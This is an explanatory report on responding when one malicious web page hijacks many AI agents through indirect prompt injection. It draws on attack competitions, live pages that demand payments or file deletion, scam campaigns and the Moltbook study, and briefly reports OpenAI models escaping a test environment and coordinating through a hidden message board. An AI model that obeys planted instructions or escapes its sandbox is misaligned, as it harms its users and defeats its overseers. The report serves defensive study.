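# Incident response when one malicious document compromises many AI agents at once

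## How can one document compromise many agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Many agents use the same few models and read the same public web pages, so an attacker who plants instructions in one page can compromise many of them at once, including agents with unrelated owners. Incident response means noticing an attack, finding out how far it has gone, stopping it and repairing the damage. Security teams have done this on ordinary computers for decades, and most of their practice carries over to agents. The exceptions mostly come from the way a language model handles text.

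### How a web page turns into an instruction

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model, which the report calls the harness, translates the model's output into actions, such as opening a page or sending a message, and translates the results into input for the model. The loop makes an agent useful because the agent can try something, see that it failed and try something else. It also allows whatever the agent reads at one step to shape what it does at the next.

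A model's context is the text it works from at a given moment. An agent's context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of the steps so far and whatever its tools have returned. If the agent uses the web, the tool results include pages written by strangers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counts several different products as web agents: browsing agents that click through sites, the search features of chatbots, and small custom programs that pull prices from shop listings or watch a page for changes. All of them combine the developer's instructions with text from outside.

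The model has no firm way to separate the developer's text from text on a stranger's page. Software first turns the whole context into one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network then process every token, regardless of its source.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into the form fields of web pages and the database behind the page ran them. Programmers fixed this by passing what users typed to the database as values, which it never runs as commands. A language model doesn't separate commands from values, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Labs can train models to give priority to the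 developer's instructions, and developers can mark which text comes from outside. Both lower the odds of an attack working, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. If that is right, responders should expect some attacks to get through rather than wait for a complete fix.

This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the attack is "indirect" because the attacker never interacts with the model directly. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 on a range of applications built around language models. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), which credits that work,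 describes the problem as one of authority. A web page's author has the right to decide what the page contains, but that right doesn't extend to what a visitor's agent does next.

Suppose a man asks his agent to compare three recipes for lentil soup and put the ingredients for the best one in his online shopping basket. One of the recipe pages includes a request that any AI agent opening it also add a jar of a particular mustard, which the soup doesn't need. A person would ignore the request. The agent may ignore it too, but if it adds the jar, a stranger has used the man's shopping account.

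Suppose 10,000 agents open the page, 600 add the mustard, and 200 of those pay for it before anyone looks. Responders need all three numbers: 10,000 agents were exposed, 600 were compromised, and 200 did harm. People easily confuse exposure with compromise. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injected instruction and the success of the attack as separate events, and warns that a detector trained on the presence of injected instructions may pick up suspicious wording without showing whether the attack controls what the model does.

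### Three routes from one attack to many agents

The mustard page works by shared-source exposure, which means that many agents read the same document without passing anything to one another. According to *AgentSys* (2026), indirect injection is so dangerous partly because an attacker can seed instructions across many pages and compromise multiple agents without interacting with them. Under Reid and colleagues' definition, the 10,000 shopping agents aren't a multi-agent system, because none of them affects any other. They still form a fleet, meaning all the deployed agents that share a model, a platform or a source of content, whoever owns them.

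Reid and colleagues point out that when many agents come from one specification, one flaw repeats identically across all of them, which doesn't happen in a workforce of people who think for themselves. The result is correlated failure, meaning that agents fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. This can be hard to recognise because, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns, it may look just like agreement, with every agent reaching the same conclusion and none raising a problem.

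Responders to shared-source exposure should target the document itself. If the site owner deletes the malicious line, or a search service stops returning the page, agents that come later are safe from that copy. Switching off one compromised agent protects only its owner. Responders also have to work out which agents read the page before it came down, and probably nobody has a complete list.

Agent-to-agent spread is different because a compromised agent passes the malicious instructions on to other agents. Suppose the man's agent saves the recipe, including the mustard line, in a notes file he shares with his sister, and her agent reads the file when it plans her week. Deleting the page now doesn't help her or anyone further along the chain, because her agent got the instructions from the file. The responder has to break the connections between agents and clean the shared files before other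 agents read them.

How far a compromise can spread between agents depends on how often they are in contact. Reid and colleagues consulted people from several companies, including online marketplaces, insurers and startups, and found that, as of mid-2026, few had deliberately connected their agents to each other. Coding tools were an exception, since some start extra agents to work on parts of a job. But agents working for different people in the same organisation can already come into contact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. This suggests that a compromise is most likely to spread within a company through an ordinary file, which most people don't think of as a connection between programs.

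The remaining route is shared infrastructure, where the other agents never need to see the malicious text. An agent acts with credentials, the keys and permissions that let it into accounts and services. If those credentials are too broad, whoever controls one agent can reach the rest. In the soup story, this would happen if the shopping service had given every customer's agent the same key, so that one hijacked agent could open every basket. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar problem in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. Its default permissions would let an attacker who had compromised one agent reach the memories of others. Amazon then added a warning to its documentation that the defaults were for development and testing.

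A search for every agent that opened the bad page would miss these victims. Responders can help them by revoking credentials, narrowing permissions and checking what the hijacked agent touched. An attack can also use more than one route, so the first explanation that fits the evidence may cover only some of the damage. For example, blocking the page won't stop copies of its text from circulating in shared files.

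### The parties

Five kinds of party can do something about such an attack. One company may fill several of these roles, as large AI companies often do.

| Party | Role | What it could do about the mustard |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Trains and serves the model | Make the model less likely to follow lines of this kind, for every agent that uses it |
| Platform | Sits between lab and deployer; hosts agents or supplies their tools, search or memory | Pause the agents it hosts, or cancel their keys |
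| Deployer | Runs an agent and grants it access to data and tools | Stop its own agent and check its own basket |
| Search or page-fetching provider | Finds or downloads pages for agents | Stop returning the page |
| Site owner | Publishes the page | Delete the line |

A deployer may be a bank with thousands of agents or, as in this example, one person. Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents are examples of platforms. The site owner may be the attacker or an innocent person whose comment section the attacker used.

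Liability for the damage is unsettled. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* summarises work on hostile web content by researchers at Google DeepMind. They ask whether the agent's operator, the model's provider or the owner of the web domain would be liable if a compromised agent committed a financial crime, and they call this an "accountability gap". In practice, a party that doesn't know whether the problem is its own may wait for another to act.

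### The incident response cycle

Most organisations that plan for security incidents start from a published framework. A standard one in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued the third revision of its Special Publication 800-61 in April 2025. Its authors, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, define an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority. A violation of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy also counts, as does an imminent threat of one. They arrange the work under six functions:

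- Govern: set the organisation's strategy, expectations and policy for security risk, including who has authority to do what.
- Identify: understand the organisation's current risks.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on an incident once someone has detected it.
- Recover: restore whatever the incident affected.

Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation and continue whether or not there is an incident. Detect, Respond and Recover are the incident response itself. Lessons from any of the six are used to improve all of them. The previous revision, from 2012, showed a simpler cycle in which a separate team handled an incident and reviewed it afterwards. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually dealt with each one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months,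 so they advise organisations to share lessons as they learn them.

Two guides adapt this cycle to AI. One is the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0*, published in July 2025 by OWASP, a software security community that also maintains a well-known list of the top ten vulnerabilities in generative AI. Project members realised that they would probably be called in when an AI system went wrong, but found little public guidance. They wrote the guide for security staff without deep knowledge of AI, and it is meant to complement an organisation's existing procedures.

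OWASP defines an incident more broadly than NIST does, as any event in which an AI system's behaviour "leads to unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". The jar of mustard case clearly qualifies. Under NIST's definition, somebody would have to argue that the agent had damaged the integrity of the basket or broken a policy, and a busy security team might not bother.

The other guide is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (October 2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS. The framework follows the NIST functions one by one and covers only what is specific to AI, including agents. It divides responsibility between providers (model developers, agent developers and the companies that host them) and consumers (application developers and the organisations that use the result). Providers look after the robustness of the model and the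 infrastructure it runs on, while consumers are responsible for detecting incidents.

That last choice is awkward for an attack on a whole fleet, because a consumer sees only its own agents. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may detect malicious activity sooner because it can correlate events across its customers. CoSAI's division also leaves out the site owner and the search provider, who may be best placed to take the page down or delist it.

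### What is new

Most established incident response practices still apply. Microsoft advises its customers' security teams to keep one person clearly in command and to make stopping the harm the first priority while investigating in parallel. Three things change when one document compromises many agents.

The attacker does not need to break into any machine. Researchers have shown that a web page could make OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, send a user's private data elsewhere, and OWASP stresses that the demonstration exploited no software bug. The agent read a page, as it was designed to, and used access that its user had given it. An investigator who looks for a stolen password or malware may find neither, and the agent's actions may look much like its ordinary work.

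A language model may also give different results for the same input. Two copies of the soup agent could read the same page an hour apart and only one of them buy the mustard. Microsoft describes a conventional investigation as one in which responders replay what happened, find the defect, fix it, and replay again to prove that the fix worked. With a language model, a test in which the agent behaves well doesn't show that it behaved well during the incident, and one clean run after a fix is only weak evidence that the fix worked. CoSAI tells organisations to keep the model's raw output from the time of the incident because they may not be able to reproduce it.

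Divided ownership also makes the attack harder to recognise and stop. A company can usually disconnect an infected network because it owns the network. The 600 agents that took the mustard may belong to 600 households, each of which sees one unwanted jar and has no reason to suspect an attack. The supermarket, the platform or the lab might see the pattern, but perhaps none of them has authority over all the agents. Reid and colleagues list this among the problems that no deploying organisation can solve by itself, and add that organisations that discover incidents internally tend not to share what they know.

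## How strongly do failures correlate across agents?

A malicious page that compromised one agent is more likely than most to have compromised the next. If 10,000 agents read the same page, multiplying 10,000 by an average attack success rate may therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how many it compromised. Some of the best evidence on the strength of this correlation comes from contests in which people attacked AI agents for prize money.

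### Why the average misleads

Call each time an agent opens the page a read. A read succeeds, from the attacker's point of view, if the page compromises the agent. Let p be the average success rate over all the malicious documents an agent might meet. The correlation between two reads of one document, written ρ (rho), compares how often both succeed with how often they would both succeed by coincidence:

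ρ = [P(both succeed) − p²] ÷ [p(1 − p)]

If the reads are independent, ρ is 0. If a document always compromises both agents or neither, ρ is 1. For N reads of one document, the expected number of compromised agents is Np, whatever the correlation. What correlation changes is the variance, which measures the spread around that average:

Variance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical miss.

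Suppose 10,000 agents each read the document once, and each read has a 1% chance of compromising the agent. If outcomes are independent, responders should expect 100 compromised agents, with a standard deviation of about 10. They would almost never see fewer than 70 or more than 130.

Now suppose instead that 2% of malicious documents work half the time and the rest never work. The average is still 100 compromised agents, because half of 2% is 1%. But two reads of the same document now both succeed 0.5% of the time (2% × ½ × ½), fifty times as often as if they were independent. That makes ρ about 0.49 and the standard deviation about 700. The outcomes are even more lopsided than that standard deviation suggests, since 98% of documents compromise no agents and each of the rest compromises about 5,000. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many agents are compromised in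 the worst cases.

In this example, each agent that reads a document containing a working attack has an independent 50% chance of following it. Their failures still correlate because nobody knows in advance which documents work, and one success is strong evidence that this one does. Before any reports come in, a responder should estimate a 1% chance that any given reader was compromised. After one confirmed case, that estimate rises to 50% for every other reader, and the expected number of compromised agents across the fleet rises from 100 to about 5,000.

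Much weaker correlation also matters in a large fleet. A ρ of 0.01 would be very hard to notice by comparing two agents, but with 10,000 reads it raises the standard deviation from 10 to 100.

### Attacks that work once tend to work again

The most useful data come from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In each of the 41 scenarios, the agent had a half-finished task and the attacker could put text in one place, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini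 2.5 Pro.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, attacks that had already worked on a model worked on it again at least half the time. For Opus 4.5, an ordinary attempt had one chance in 200 of succeeding, while one that had already worked had at least one chance in two. With those two numbers, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.5, very close to the value in the invented example.

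This estimate is rough and probably too high for a real fleet. Each rerun repeated the same conversation up to the point where the agent read the malicious text, whereas deployed agents read a page during different tasks. The organisers also capped the sample at nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so it doesn't represent all successful attacks equally.

They also ran each attack against the other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they succeeded 1%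 to 5% of the time.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a general weakness in how language models follow instructions, while an attack on a weak model may rely on something simpler. Participants could also watch an attack succeed on one model and adapt it for others, which the organisers acknowledge could inflate the transfer rates, and the sample of 44 attacks is small. Still, the asymmetry is large enough for responders to use. If a page has compromised agents on a robust model, owners of agents on weaker models should assume theirs are affected too. A compromise of a weak model is much weaker evidence that agents on strong models are affected.

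*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports attack success rates near 100% across diverse models and scenarios in an earlier public competition. The low percentages from 2026 count every attempt, including failed drafts, but participants eventually broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

All of these models are now old. Gray Swan has continued the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. Attackers and models have changed since the transfer results were published, so the general pattern is more likely to hold than the exact percentages.

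### Models also share ordinary mistakes

Models share many mistakes even when no attacker is looking for weaknesses they have in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, with more options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

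Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer but more similar errors. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A deployer who buys models from two companies for variety may get little of it.

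Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers picked a language model at random to rank applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers' rankings had been unrelated. The average rejection rate was the same in both cases, as with the malicious documents.

More recent work casts doubt on how much mixing model families helps. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from five families. It used probes, small classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity, to measure how often two models accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both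 models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly.

The explanation is in the formula for two errors happening together. Rearranged for two reads with the same success rate, it is:

P(both succeed) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the rate at which two agents would fail together by coincidence, and the rest of the joint failure rate comes from correlation. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors because error rates were high. Successful injections are much rarer. In the running example, coincidence contributes 0.01 percentage points to the joint compromise rate and correlation contributes 0.49, so almost all joint compromises come from correlation. Lowering ρ should therefore help more against injections than it did against false claims. The comparison is loose, though, because answering a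 quiz question wrongly is a different failure from obeying instructions planted in a web page.

### What the labs' success rates leave out

Labs publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Several of the figures below also appeared in VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and SecurityWeek.

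| Model | Test | Success rate for attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser agent, per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6, three versions (August 2026) | OpenAI's own indirect injection tests | 2.94% to 3.77% | TechRepublic |
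| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | One adaptive attack in an email scenario | 53.6%, down from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0 | SecurityWeek |

The rates have clearly fallen, and later Anthropic models continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes it as the company's most robust model on Gray Swan's benchmark. But readers can't use the rows to rank the labs. The Gemini figure is old and comes from a single method that keeps adjusting the attack until it works. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, covered only one kind of connection to outside content and only attacks OpenAI already knew about.

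These figures also don't show how much success rates vary between attacks. A rate of 3% could mean that every attack works 3% of the time, or that 3% of attacks work every time. If 10,000 agents read the same malicious document, about 300 would be compromised in the first case. In the second, usually none would be, but 3% of documents would compromise all 10,000. Labs could settle which case is closer to the truth by publishing how often a successful attack works again on the same model, as Dziemian and colleagues did.

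A perfect score on the 129 browser scenarios doesn't rule out the running example, in which 2% of documents work. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might do, zero successes would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 2.3% of scenarios being breakable. Real attackers don't sample at random, so the true uncertainty is larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

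A lower average may also leave the worst case unchanged. Suppose better training cuts the share of malicious documents that work from 2% to 0.2%. Successful attacks become ten times rarer, and the expected number of compromised agents per document falls from 100 to 10. But each document that works still compromises 5,000 agents. To reduce that number, a defence has to make these documents fail on more of the agents that read them, or limit how many agents read them.

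For planning, assuming that a malicious document will compromise every agent that reads it is closer to the truth than assuming that agents fail independently. Anthropic writes in the Fable 5.1 card that one email sent to a thousand inboxes "compromises every agent that summarizes it". That is too strong as a literal claim, since attacks that worked once often failed when Gray Swan reran them.

Anthropic adds two further layers of protection in some of its products. A probe inspects tool outputs before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic points out that an attack would have to defeat both. That should lower the success rate considerably. But every agent using the default settings has the same two layers, so a document that gets past both on one agent has a good chance of getting past them on the others.

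### Monoculture and shared environments

Security researchers borrowed the word monoculture from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six colleagues argued that the dominance of Microsoft's software had made much of the world's computing vulnerable in the same way. Kim and colleagues connect their hiring simulation to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed in theory that employers can be worse off when they all rely on the same screening algorithm.

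*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents inside one organisation. It uses "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, and warns that testing one agent in isolation may miss it. For failures in general, it suggests multiplying the rate seen in simulation by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. This is sensible for an average, but it doesn't account for correlation. Doubling p in the running example raises the expected number of compromised agents from 100 to 200, far short of the 5,000 that a correlated failure could compromise.

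The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, extended the argument in August 2026. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is mainly about agents that start pursuing harmful goals because of something in their surroundings, whether or not anyone intended it. He distinguishes goals that spread between agents from goals that agents pick up from a shared environment, such as a lab's internal code repository or a very common website. A feature of that environment that triggers bad behaviour could trigger it in all the agents working there at once.

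Anderson thinks this weakens a common argument for the safety of current models, that they show no sign of consistently pursuing a hidden goal across situations. Agents that are all in the same situation could fail together without having a consistent goal. He cautions that such failures have many possible explanations, and that how strongly they would correlate across copies of a model, or across different models, depends on which explanation is right. He also considers correlated failures less dangerous than agents that deliberately coordinate.

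Anderson's main evidence is an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. Anderson adds that the agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and that one agent cited its peers' actions in its written reasoning as a reason to continue. No malicious document caused the incident, so it is better evidence for agent-to-agent spread than for shared-source exposure. Even as evidence for spread it is ambiguous, because Anderson thinks the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat on their task. The competition data is much stronger evidence for correlated failure through a shared document.

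### Would a more varied fleet be safer?

Real agents differ in their models, instructions and permissions. Each of these differences makes a document that works on one agent less likely to work on another, though some help more than others.

Suppose agents on model A do half of the 10,000 reads and agents on model B do the other half. As before, 2% of documents work on each model, and each of those compromises half of the agents on that model that read it. If no document works on both models, 4% of documents compromise 2,500 agents each. Incidents are half as large but twice as common, so the average stays at 100 compromised agents per document. If 60% of the documents that work on one model also work on the other, 1.2% of documents still compromise 5,000 agents each and another 1.6% compromise 2,500 each. The 60% is invented, but it is within the range of rates at which attacks on Opus 4.5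 transferred to other models.

| Fleet of 10,000 reads | Expected compromised | Average ρ | Standard deviation | Compromised by a document that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | 100 | 0 | 10 | About 100 each time |
| One model | 100 | 0.49 | 700 | 5,000 |
| Two models, 60% of working documents shared | 100 | 0.39 | 625 | 5,000 or 2,500 |
| Two models, no working documents shared | 100 | 0.24 | 490 | 2,500 |

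With realistic transfer between models, adding a second model reduces the standard deviation by only about a tenth, and the worst document is as bad as before.

Different instructions and tasks probably help more, although the evidence is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with text like that doesn't need to know what each agent is doing. But the techniques that worked best on coding agents mostly differed from those that worked best on agents using other tools or operating a computer screen, so a page that compromises shopping agents may have little effect on coding agents. However, shopping pages are read mostly by shopping agents, so agents that read the same document tend to have similar tasks.

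Permissions limit what an agent can do once it has followed the malicious document. If only one in ten of the 5,000 compromised agents can pay without asking its user, there are at most 500 unwanted purchases. The number harmed falls by 90%, though just as many agents are compromised. I think differences in permissions are the most dependable kind of variety, because they limit harm even when the attack succeeds.

 

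The running example understates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that documents arrive at random. Real attackers can choose what to publish, and they gain most from text that works on the most popular model. A widely used model therefore attracts more attacks, and those attacks affect more agents. This is a reason to use a variety of models across the economy, even where a single deployer gains little from that variety.

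Using a mix of models can also raise the overall failure rate, most clearly when the alternative model is weaker. On the 2,679 rerun attacks, Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the time and Qwen3 VL 235B failed 53% of the time. A deployer who moved half of its agents from Opus 4.5 to Qwen3 VL 235B would raise its average failure rate on those attacks to about 28%, about eleven times Opus 4.5's rate. The comparison favors Opus 4.5 because most of the attacks came from contests against less robust models. But the attacks that did break Opus 4.5 also worked well on all the other models, so the switch would have given little protection against them.

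Using several models also makes a system harder to run. Gradient Institute notes that a diverse system may be less consistent or efficient. A deployer with three models has to test all three and wait for three labs to respond to an attack. If every agent uses the same model, a single fix from the lab can protect them all at once. For most deployers, it probably makes sense to use the most robust model available and look for variety elsewhere.

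Anderson recommends that the model monitoring an agent come from a different family than the agent. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that this alone may achieve little. Gradient Institute's broader advice includes human review and rule-based checks, such as a fixed spending limit. The limit is enforced without processing the page's text, so nothing written there can raise it.

Deployers' agents may also be using fewer or more different models than their records show. When certain safeguards block a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's products can pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An agent listed under one model may therefore have read the malicious page with another. Responders need to know which model handled each read before they use transfer rates to estimate which other agents were compromised.

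## What has happened in public so far?

Researchers have found thousands of web pages that contain instructions for AI agents and shown in tests that such instructions can work. Confirmed harm is much rarer. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case in which one web document caused harm through many independently owned agents.

News stories often don't distinguish between these kinds of evidence. If a page contains instructions to send money to a stranger, somebody has probably attempted a theft, but an agent may never have opened the page, let alone sent money.

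### Pages found on the web

The widest searches for prompt injections use Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. In April 2026 Google described a sweep of several snapshots. Its researchers searched for phrases common in prompt injections, had the Gemini model judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. They needed the extra steps because most initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quote an injection to explain it.

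Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as instructions to change the tone of an AI assistant's replies. Others were meant to make assistants add context to summaries, promote the site owner's business or stay away from the site. A small number were meant to steal data, and some to make agents delete the files on their users' machines. Google judged the attempts crude and mostly the work of individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes, and it did not name any agent that had followed the instructions.

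Google also found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts behind that figure, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, found by searching 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot. That is about eight pages per million. Site operators, rather than commenters or other outsiders, had placed about 80% of these injections. Two further sources, which scan for servers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. More than half of these were meant to make AI systems produce junk, and only 13 were meant to extract private information.

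The injections usually failed. The researchers gave 100 of them to 13 models, in four page formats, and asked each model to summarise the page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed it most often, in 4.2% of runs, while closed-source models followed it in 0.6%. The models had no accounts or tools, so these rates are only a rough guide to what deployed agents would do.

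The pages also last a long time. About two-thirds of those that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection then. A page like this exposes agents a few at a time, and a responder who finds it today may have to search a year or more of records.

Security companies have searched for more serious attempts. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live sites that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026. One contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others contained instructions to reveal a secret key, make a donation, or delete what looks like a backup folder. Some are much less alarming. One site owner wanted credit in AI summaries and repeated mentions of cows, and another wanted a poem about corn. Sewani concludes that criminals have "actively weaponized" the technique, but identifies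 no agent that obeyed any of the ten pages.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, is based on web data from Palo Alto Networks' security products. It presents 12 cases in detail and sorts the wider collection by the attacker's aim. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past an AI content moderator (9.5%). Unit 42 did not publish the total behind these percentages, and neither did Google for its sweep.

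Another case, not among those 12, was a scam advertisement for military glasses whose creator tried to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt of its kind on a live site, but knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad reviewer. Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker intended, so a page meant to make agents delete a database counts as "critical" even if no agent has ever done so.

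These surveys overlap, so their totals can't be added together. For example, the site with the $5,000 PayPal request is in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's.

Sources disagree somewhat about how organised these injections are. Sewani argues that similar wording on several sites suggests shared tools rather than isolated experiments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint findings and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Similar wording is weak evidence of coordination, because people also copy jokes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and the most common one only makes a model output random numbers.

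### Payment scams aimed at agents

Better evidence of organised fraud came in July 2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company found on live sites. One used fake software documentation, where an agent looking for help with a programming task would find a demand for a $3 licence, payable by card or in cryptocurrency.

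Zscaler traced the site to an account on the code-sharing platform GitHub with ten repositories, each linking to a site of this kind. One of the ten is a page selling running shoes that Unit 42 had listed in March as a separate case. The two cases were apparently part of the same small group of scams.

Zscaler built an agent to test whether the fake documentation would work. The agent could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and Zscaler ran it with 26 models in an isolated test environment with no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

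Nobody has identified a deployed agent that paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that it came from earlier attacks. An agent could still have paid by card, which the site also accepted, and that payment wouldn't appear in the wallet. The site also requested payment from human visitors, so even a payment of the requested amount could have come from a person.

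The other campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attacker wanted AI systems to accept a fake site as the real one and recommend it. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when other web pages were included, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake when it was the only page supplied. Two agents running the same model could therefore judge the same page differently, depending on what else they had read.

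These campaigns are small, but criminals seem to be investing in the method. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injection attacks on AI agents.

### The Moltbook study

The largest public demonstration took place on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Many of them run on OpenClaw, an always-on assistant that anyone can configure and extend. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes an attempt to find out how many agents were really active there and whether strangers' posts could make them act.

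The researchers wrote posts containing a link to a website they controlled. Opening the link did no damage. The site only recorded each visitor's internet address, which gave a rough location.

The researchers first practised on their own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus. They copied Moltbook's feed of new posts, replaced one post with a draft of their own, and watched whether the agents ignored it, voted, commented or opened the link. The agents largely ignored posts that used simple injection patterns, and skipped or voted down those that looked like spam. The researchers revised their drafts until they had versions that worked consistently.

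Getting agents to see the posts was harder. Automated cryptocurrency spam filled the main forum, so a new post stayed near the top for only five to ten minutes. Moltbook also limited how often each account could post and suspended accounts for repetitive posts. The researchers therefore published many different posts from several accounts, mostly automatically. They also voted for their own posts. On one post, 14 of the 35 votes came from Zenity Labs' accounts.

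The site recorded more than 1,600 visits in less than a week, from over 1,000 unique addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States accounted for 468 of the addresses and Germany, in second place, for 72.

This is good evidence that strangers can influence many agents around the world through text alone. It is weaker evidence about what one malicious document could do, because the total comes from many posts. Nobody knows how many agents read each post, so it is impossible to calculate a success rate to compare with those from Gray Swan's competition or to estimate how strongly the outcomes correlated.

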